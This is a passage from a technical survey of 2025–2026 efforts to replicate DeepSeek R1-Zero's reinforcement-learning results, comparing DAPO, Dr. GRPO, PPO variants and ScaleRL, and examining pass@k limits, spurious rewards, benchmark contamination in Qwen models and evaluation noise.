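In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, tried to match DeepSeek's 47.0% on AIME 2024. They started from the same base model as DeepSeek but used PPO instead of GRPO, dropped the KL penalty and the format reward, and collected 129,000 problems. Their model scored 48.1%, which is best described as a tie, since 1.1 points on a 30-problem exam is a third of one problem. It was also slightly ahead on MATH500 (92.2% to 91.6%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (55.5% to 55.0%).

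Hu and colleagues also report, correctly, that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but their steps were much larger. Each used 128 problems with 64 attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts, compared with 512 in each of DeepSeek's steps. Over about 1,200 steps, their model made about 9.8 million attempts, roughly twice as many as in DeepSeek's run.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), working mainly at ByteDance and Tsinghua, reached 50% from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in *DAPO*. The paper is dated 17 March, 56 days after R1's release. Their first attempt, which used standard GRPO, reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and noted that other groups had run into similar trouble.

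Using only the formula, a capable team scored 30%, while DeepSeek had scored 47%. This 17-point gap is about the best available measure of what was missing from DeepSeek's account. Outsiders closed it in under two months, long before DeepSeek published its settings in September, though they may not have found the same solutions. Hu and colleagues got almost the same score as Yu and colleagues without most of their changes, so there was probably no single missing technique that explained the gap.

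Yu and colleagues report using half as many training steps as DeepSeek. This comparison is fairer because both groups used 512 attempts for each update, although Yu and colleagues also generated attempts that they discarded before training. By the time of the survey, VAPO, a version of PPO that uses two of DAPO's corrections, had reached 60.4% from the same base model.

Two more projects appeared in March. Liu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and two Singapore universities, studied what GRPO and the base models each contributed. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 43.3% in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Those 216 GPU hours would cost about $430 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), from HKUST, TikTok and a Beijing university, tested the method on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral, because most replications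 had used only Qwen2.5.

The table lists the projects in approximate date order. Each upper limit on the number of days comes from a later paper that cites the project. Zhang and colleagues compiled the figures for SimpleRL-Reason, Open-R1 and DeepScaleR from those projects' own reports. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Project | Days after R1 | Starting model | Training problems | Hardware or cost | AIME 2024, before → after | Figures from |
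|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero (UC Berkeley) | 4 | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | 2 GPUs, under $30 | – | Pan and colleagues; The Independent |
| SimpleRL-Reason (HKUST) | 60 or fewer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | – | 16.7% → 36.7% | Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Open-R1 (Hugging Face) | 12–39 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Up to 220,000, with R1's solutions | – | – → 36.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
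| DeepScaleR (Agentica) | 60 or fewer | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 40,000 | – | 28.9% → 43.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun, Tsinghua) | 56 or fewer | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | – | – → 48.1% | Hu and colleagues |
| DAPO (ByteDance, Tsinghua) | 56 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | – | Near 0% → 50% | Yu and colleagues |
| Dr. GRPO (Sea AI Lab) | 60 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, levels 3–5 | 8 A100s for 27 hours | 16.7% → 43.3% | Liu and colleagues |
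| SimpleRL-Zoo (HKUST, TikTok) | 40–70 | Ten models, 0.5B to 32B | – | – | – | *SimpleRL-Zoo* |

Differences of a few points between rows mean little because the number of attempts per problem varied. Hu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts and Yu and colleagues averaged 32, while a score of 43.3% is consistent with solving 13 of the 30 problems in a single pass.

Of the projects in the table, only Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO matched a DeepSeek RL result on the same base model. DeepScaleR beat its target model, but with DeepSeek's help. TinyZero and the 7-billion-parameter runs showed the same upward trend on a narrow task or a smaller model. The Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO teams also used a company's computers, and neither paper gives the hardware or the cost, so the $30 and $430 figures are a poor guide to the cost of reproducing the 32-billion-parameter result. These findings largely fit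 the simplified-recipe view, since the simple recipe reproduced well and nobody here attempted the whole pipeline. But the 17 points that Yu and colleagues recovered by themselves are an example of know-how spreading.

### How DAPO changed GRPO

DAPO stands for "decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization". Yu and colleagues removed the KL penalty and made four changes to the rest of GRPO. Their objective, with $o_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of attempt $i$, is

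$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{low},\,1+\varepsilon_{high})\,A_i\big)\right], \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

and it uses only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

**Asymmetric clipping.** In the GRPO runs, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, collapsed early. When entropy is very low, all the attempts at a problem come out nearly the same, so GRPO has little to compare. Yu and colleagues attributed the collapse to the upper clipping limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the cap for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which a probability can't reach. The limit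 therefore restricts only the unlikely tokens that might lead to new approaches. They raised the upper limit to $\varepsilon_{high} = 0.28$ but kept the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it too would let training push the probability of rare tokens down to zero.

The change looks tiny, but it compounds. If a useful token starts at 1% and each batch can multiply its probability by at most 1.2, it needs about 22 batches to reach 50%. At 1.28 it needs 16. (This is a simplification, since the updates for other tokens also move the probability.)

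Clipping matters here because Yu and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of attempts. Hu and colleagues made only one, so clipping never took effect. That may be partly why they could do without this correction.

**Dynamic sampling.** GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all the attempts in its group receive the same score. As the model improves, it solves more of the training problems on every attempt, so a batch of 512 problems contains fewer useful ones and each update becomes noisier. DAPO keeps drawing new problems and discarding the uniform groups until the batch is full. This requires more attempts, but Yu and colleagues found that training time hardly changed, because the longest attempts already take up most of the generation time and the model needed fewer steps.

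**Token-level loss.** Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each attempt, then over the attempts. Every attempt counts equally, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt. DAPO adds up the loss over all the tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens. If a group has one attempt of 1,000 tokens and another of 4,000, GRPO gives each half the weight, while DAPO gives the longer one four fifths. Yu and colleagues made this change because very long attempts often descended into repetition or gibberish, which GRPO's averaging barely penalized.

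**Over-long answers.** Training software has to cut attempts off somewhere. By default a truncated attempt counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished. Yu and colleagues first left truncated attempts out of the update altogether, which made training much steadier. They then tried a gradual penalty, added to the score for correctness:

$$R_{length} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{up to } 16{,}384 \text{ tokens} \\ (16{,}384 - |o|)/4{,}096 & \text{from there to } 20{,}480 \text{ tokens} \\ -1 & \text{beyond that}\end{cases}$$

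DAPO scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone, so it would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Yu and colleagues added the changes to the run one after another:

| Training run | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30% |
| + leave out truncated attempts | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
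| + token-level loss | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain and token-level loss the smallest, though Yu and colleagues say token-level loss also made training more stable. Each gain depends on which changes were already in place, so dynamic sampling might have added less if it had come first.

They also rewrote their training problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, they specified the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asked for $k + m + n$, which is 19. A program can check a whole number without having to recognize all the ways of writing the same expression. This step doesn't appear in the formula, and written methods tend to leave out steps like it.

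### The biases that Dr. GRPO removes

Liu and colleagues published their correction to GRPO four days after DAPO. They noticed that GRPO divides by the length of the attempt and by the standard deviation of the group's scores, neither of which belongs in the standard policy gradient. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions.

Dividing by length gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token and short correct answers a larger reward per token. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two correct, each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.00058 per token for a 1,000-token answer and about −0.00014 per token for a 4,000-token answer. Because the penalty per token shrinks with length, wrong answers tend to get longer during training.

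This matters for interpreting R1-Zero, because many people took its increasingly long answers as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the score improved, so some of the growth seems to be useful. But under GRPO they kept growing after the score had levelled off, and wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. *RL in Name Only* (2025) also supports the explanation. In its experiments, which used a form of supervised fine-tuning, training on correct and incorrect attempts together produced longer outputs than training on the correct ones alone.

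R1-Zero itself may not have had this bias, because the formula in the January R1 paper, unlike the 2024 one, doesn't show the division by length.

Without the division by the standard deviation, each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean. The mean score in the example is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 instead of +1.73, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 instead of −0.58. The ratio between the two stays the same, but how much this problem counts compared with others changes. In the table below, "total push" is the sum of the eight advantages, ignoring their signs.

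| Correct out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | Total push | Dr. GRPO: correct / wrong | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 5.29 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 6.93 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 3.00 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 8.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 5.29 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 1.75 |

GRPO has a difficulty bias because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets 66% as much total weight as one that it solves half the time, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO, which skips this division.

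People often overstate the effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that very easy and very hard problems get larger advantages than evenly balanced ones. That is true for the one attempt whose result differs from the others (2.65, against 1.00 for an attempt at a balanced problem), but the balanced problem still has the larger total under either rule.

The extra weight may not be harmful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) tested the rules on 6,000 simulated problems, each with a single adjustable success rate. GRPO moved relatively faster on the hardest problems and raised the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 99%. Someone who mainly wants progress on hard problems might want to keep this "bias". The simulation contains no language model, though, and learning one problem cannot affect another, so it shows how the formula behaves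 but little about how a real model would learn.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both deal with the length problem, but in different ways:

| | Weight of each token in attempt $i$ | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $1/(G \cdot \lvert o_i\rvert)$ | Tokens in long attempts count less |
| DAPO | $1/\sum_j \lvert o_j\rvert$ | Equal within a group; lower in groups with long attempts |
| Dr. GRPO | $1/(G \cdot L)$, with $L$ a constant such as the token limit | Equal everywhere |

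DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation. (This is why it makes no difference that DAPO scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.)

Liu and colleagues point out that the advantage in Dr. GRPO is the same, up to a constant factor, as in REINFORCE leave-one-out, an older method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. In the example, leave-one-out would give a correct attempt an advantage of $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.857$, which is 8/7 times the 0.75 from Dr. GRPO. Much of the progress in early 2025 came from removing parts of GRPO until it resembled older, simpler RL.

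### Where the replications agreed and differed

Most teams dropped the KL penalty, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo. Liu and colleagues explain that in chatbot training, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the learned reward model is accurate. An automatic answer check stays reliable as the model changes, so the penalty is less necessary, and dropping it saves memory because the reference model is no longer needed. Hu and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model and got the best results without it. In Skywork-OR1, another replication, the penalty held the model so close to its starting point that its AIME score stopped improving. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still saw large gains. DeepSeek's own penalty was small.

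**Problem difficulty.** Nearly all teams removed problems that the model always or never solved. The never-solved problems gave no learning signal, and the DeepScaleR team also removed them because many had wrong or uncheckable reference answers. Hu and colleagues finished their 32-billion-parameter run with 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. Teams disagreed about what to do with problems that become easy during training. The Skywork-OR1 team dropped them after each pass through the data. The MiMo team found that this made training unstable, so it kept a pool of easy problems and drew from it 10% of the time.

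Outside researchers also disagreed about how many problems to train on. Hu and colleagues found that performance soon plateaued with the 7,500 problems in MATH but kept improving with a larger, more varied set. The LIMR project argued for about 1,000 carefully chosen problems, and DAPO, trained on 17,000 problems, beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on 129,000.

**Context length.** If the token limit is too low, training penalizes sound reasoning for exceeding it. DeepScaleR raised the limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and the score improved each time. Skywork-OR1 also raised it in stages, up to 32,000. Starting with a low limit saves money early in training, when long attempts are mostly wasted. Leaving truncated attempts out of the update gave DAPO its first six points, but Skywork-OR1 found no lasting benefit from doing so. The two runs differed in base model and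 length limit, so both results may well be right.

**PPO or GRPO.** Hu and colleagues got PPO to work by changing one setting. PPO estimates the advantage of each token by combining the value model's predictions at that token and all later ones, and a constant $\lambda$ controls how fast the influence of later tokens fades. With the common value of 0.95, a score that arrives 100 tokens later keeps $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of its direct weight. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so almost nothing of the final result gets back to the beginning. With $\lambda = 1$ (and no discount for delay), the sum collapses to

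$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final score and $V(s_t)$ the value model's prediction at token $t$. That is nearly the same as Dr. GRPO's advantage, with the value model's prediction in place of the group average. It is hardly surprising, then, that the two families of algorithm ended up with similar scores. Logic-RL did find PPO better than GRPO, but only on a set of logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the competing algorithms are not significantly different in theory, and that the changes were mostly engineering for stability.

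**Checking answers.** Almost everyone scored answers as simply right or wrong, and the quality of the checker mattered. Bespoke Labs, which built one of the distillation data sets, kept only 25% of R1's solutions with a rule-based check, but 73% with a language model as the judge. If both figures are right, the rule-based check rejected many correct answers because of how R1 had written them. The same error during RL would penalize the model for correct answers, which is presumably why DAPO's use of whole-number answers was worth the effort.

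### Shared training software

DeepSeek's January paper left out the training software, but outsiders already had their own. ByteDance's verl, the independent OpenRLHF and Hugging Face's TRL all existed before R1, which largely explains how a group at Berkeley got something running in four days. Pan and colleagues built TinyZero on verl. Yu and colleagues also used verl, and Hu and colleagues extended OpenRLHF. TRL also had GRPO code early on, but a Chinese tutorial from that time, *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻* (roughly, "Reproducing DeepSeek-R1-Zero's aha moment yourself"), told readers to install the development version because Hugging Face hadn't yet released the code.

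A correction such as a different upper clipping limit takes only a few lines of code, and once someone has added it to a shared framework, other users can try it without rebuilding anything. *UloRL* (2025), a July project on very long outputs, built on verl and used DAPO's dynamic sampling, token-level loss and removal of the KL penalty. MiMo took asymmetric clipping and dynamic sampling from DAPO, while VAPO took asymmetric clipping and the token-level loss. Few groups adopted a competitor's whole recipe. Groups also reused data. According to Zhang and colleagues, 72,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems came mainly from Open-R1's set.

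Shared code also spreads mistakes. Liu and colleagues read the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Reason and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and found that all five divided the loss by the length of the response, which PPO's formula does not do. Hu and colleagues had published a formula without this division but trained with code that included it. The error was older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues guess that it came from pre-training code, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

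Such cases make it harder to judge how far know-how has spread, because a team can benefit from a correction it doesn't understand or have a bug for months without knowing. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* was presenting Dr. GRPO to practitioners as a one-line change to use when answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

### Which choices matter at larger scale

Most of the 2025 comparisons were limited because each team tested its changes on only one or two models, usually for a short time. A change that helps early in training may make no difference later. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), from Meta and several universities, tested the choices against each other in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU hours. By comparison, DeepSeek put R1's entire training, including R1-Zero, at 147,000 GPU hours on older chips.

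They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and fitted a curve to its success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\times\frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $R_C$ is the rate after an amount of compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches as it continues. $C_{mid}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, a run that has used three times $C_{mid}$ has achieved $1/(1 + 1/9)$, or 90%, of its possible gain. The curve separates two improvements that look the same in a short experiment, a higher ceiling and a faster approach to the same ceiling.

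Khatri and colleagues changed one choice at a time from a basic recipe and found that some changes did raise the ceiling. The largest effect they report came from numerical precision. Fast generation software and training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. This is called training-inference mismatch, and it corrupts the ratio $\rho$, which should start at exactly 1. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The AI company MiniMax had already found the problem, which isn't apparent from GRPO's formula, and published the fix.

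The method of limiting updates also affected the ceiling. When a token's ratio passes DAPO's upper limit, that token drops out of the update. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the ratio but lets the token keep contributing. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole attempt, as the formula in the January R1 paper does. CISPO and GSPO both had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO's version. Larger batches and a higher token limit also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first.

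Khatri and colleagues found that the corrections that had drawn the most attention in March 2025 were less important. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, as in Dr. GRPO, gave similar results. DAPO's way of averaging the loss did best of the three they compared, but they class averaging among the choices that mainly affect speed. Dropping groups with uniform scores helped, even without DAPO's extra step of sampling replacements. Using 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts per problem made almost no difference when the batch size was fixed.

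They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed one component at a time, using 16,000 GPU hours for each run. This time, few of the removals changed the ceiling. Even going back to DAPO's clipping gave about the same ceiling, though training approached it somewhat more slowly ($B$ of 1.77 instead of 2.01). The components seem to overlap, so a good recipe can lose any one of them with little effect, while a poor recipe gains a lot from whichever it adds first. This would explain why so many teams in 2025 each reported that their own correction was important, and why Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO could reach the same score with different methods. Khatri and colleagues still advise against leaving components out, since the 32-bit fix, for example, made a difference again on a larger Llama model.

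In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000. Small groups could in principle use this method to compare recipes on short runs and extrapolate, but the runs can't be very short. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours out of their fits because the early part of a run is a poor guide. Liu and colleagues' entire run took 216 GPU hours, on slower chips. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with more, and they say that the dependence on large experiments sidelines most of the academic community.

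Almost all of ScaleRL's parts came from earlier work that MiniMax, ByteDance, academic groups and others had published over the previous months. Finding out which parts mattered took a company's budget.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau appears only at amounts of computing far beyond most groups' budgets, and that a simpler curve rising with the logarithm of computing fits the earlier results just as well. For a small team, the speed of learning may therefore matter more than the ceiling. Extrapolating to twice the computing was reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier. Khatri and colleagues had tested single-turn tasks in mathematics and some code, and left RL for agents to future work.

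## How much of the gain comes from the training and how much from the base model

Most of the 2025 replications started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and most reported their results as pass@1. Both choices make it hard to tell how much RL contributed. Pass@1 can rise because the model gained a new ability or because it uses one it already had more reliably, and Qwen models turned out to improve for some odd reasons.

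### Base and trained models compared over many attempts

RL can raise pass@1 a great deal without enabling the model to solve any problem that the base model can't. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts (pass@64). A higher pass@1 still makes the model much more useful, because users usually can't tell which of 64 answers is right.

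RL can even make pass@k worse. Take two problems that the base model solves 5% of the time, and suppose training makes one of them easy and the other hopeless:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 90% |
| Problem B | 5% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5% | 45% |
| Average pass@64 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions that other groups had released, using six sets of mathematics problems. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO models led by up to nearly 30 points at one attempt, and they also lost their leads as the number of attempts grew.

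Lucky guesses don't explain the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. Yue and colleagues also found the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is close to impossible.

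The evidence is more limited for the stronger claim that the RL-trained model's lines of reasoning were all present in the base model. It includes a test of how much probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, but that test used only two AIME problems.

They also trained the same model with six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. In every case the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So the choice of algorithm made little difference, which weakens the view that the published corrections are the valuable part of the know-how. The gap also means that a better training method could get a lot more out of the same base model, even if the base model sets the limit.

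### Whether longer or better training moves the limit

NVIDIA researchers gave the best-known reply in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), arguing that the usual runs were too short. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied mix of tasks, using a KL penalty and occasionally resetting the reference model. They reported that the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given. The starting model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, so the experiment tested RL after distillation.

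Length alone doesn't seem to be enough. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 7,500 or so problems 20 times over. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their explanation comes from the formula for pass@k. If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the benefit of raising it slightly is

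$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative of pass@$k$ with respect to a problem's single-attempt success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k = 256$, this is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1% and practically zero when $p$ is 12.5%. So once a problem has produced one success in a group of eight attempts, more training on it does almost nothing for pass@256. Standard RL still keeps training on it, which makes the model's answers less varied as a side effect.

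Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but a larger number of others dropped out, so the total went down. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. (GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. Their version gives each wrong attempt a score of −1 and doesn't subtract the average, so it pushes the model away from whatever it has just tried.)

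This is decent evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the effect is small. The full method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19, and changed it by at most 0.4 points on three other benchmarks. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

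Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an answer where variety disappears. They used the Countdown puzzle from TinyZero because a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of a PPO run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The model had almost stopped starting some valid solutions, but it could still finish them. When given the first number and operator of such a solution, it completed the solution 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without that help.

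Comparisons with base models can overstate how much RL expands what a model can do. In their figures, pass@256 rose from 22.8% before training to 38.5% at the end, which counts as an expansion by Yue and colleagues' test. But fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers were in a valid format, so much of the gain was probably the model learning to write its answer in a form that the checker could read.

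RL can extend the range of problems a model solves further when a stronger model supplies some of the solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that selects problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, runs GRPO, and repeats the cycle three times. Across five starting models, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. It is hard to credit RL with all of that gain, since some of the ability came from the stronger model.

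By late 2026 there was little doubt that ordinary RL on mathematics narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are mainly on problems the base model rarely solved, which fits the other results. Several changes to the training reduce or remove this narrowing. It is still unclear how much new ability RL can create without a teacher, and people can interpret the same results differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that RL raised a small OLMo model's pass@256 on GSM8K from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the base model already had the knowledge, although by the usual test the increase is a slight expansion of what the model can solve. Most of these experiments used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of what RL does to very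 large ones.

### Random rewards and Qwen

A reward with no information in it ought to teach a model nothing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO should behave with an unreliable checker, using a simplified model that at first leaves out clipping. The direction of learning depends on

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

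A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$, the difference between the two rates. Training with it is slower than with a perfect checker but should reach the same result. A checker that flips a coin has $J = 0$, and a model trained with it should drift in no particular direction. Experiments on programming problems showed the predicted change at $J = 0$.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, got a very different result on mathematics. (Rulin Shao's team is separate from the one behind *DeepSeekMath*.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless, and measured its score on MATH-500, which was 49.4% at the start:

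| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| It puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On Llama and OLMo 2 models, random and wrong rewards almost always left scores unchanged or lowered them. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models.

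Shao, Li and colleagues' main explanation is a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and predicted its output, because it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without (the second figure is from their table; their text gives 28.0%). Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Without any training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

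Clipping is the likely reason that random rewards can favour one habit over another. Without it, the upward and downward pushes on each token's probability should cancel out on average. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an upward push. It does block downward pushes once the probability has fallen below 0.68. Over many updates, this imbalance leads the model to do more of what it already tended to do.

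When Shao, Li and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance. They left the mechanism open in 2025 but presented clipping bias as the explanation in their February 2026 revision. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) more cautiously says that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

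Correct rewards are still useful. With them, Qwen's use of code rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which looks like actual learning. OLMo 2 models also improved substantially, but only with correct rewards.

### Whether Qwen had seen the test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, suspected something simpler, that Qwen had memorized the benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could supply the rest word for word:

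| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the incomplete text alone. This would be hard to do without having seen the problems. The figure for AIME 2024, the standard test in the replications, amounts to six of the 30 problems.

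Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of 5 and 10 steps so that the problems could not have been in any model's training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the same model before reinforcement learning. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers severely degraded its performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat the best of its own 16 earlier attempts, even with correct rewards.

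They conclude that random rewards produce gains mainly because of contamination, meaning test problems in the training data. The memorization is well established, but I put less weight on the arithmetic experiment than they do.

Random arithmetic differs from competition problems in more than its novelty, and the reward also differed, giving partial credit for close answers. The habit of writing code and the memorized answers may both have contributed to the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorized answers by examining Qwen's internal layers, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes part of its conclusion.

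### Small tests and weak baselines

The scores are also less reliable than they look. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines which tokens the model samples. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points. Variation of this size is expected on AIME, since a model with a 30% chance on each of 30 problems would be expected to have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or 8.4 points, between runs. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8.

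They then tested many published models again under the same conditions, averaging ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| – with Dr. GRPO | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| – with SimpleRL-Zoo's RL | 14.0% | 4.3% | 77.9% |
| – with Open-Reasoner-Zero's RL | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
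| – with Alibaba's own post-training | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
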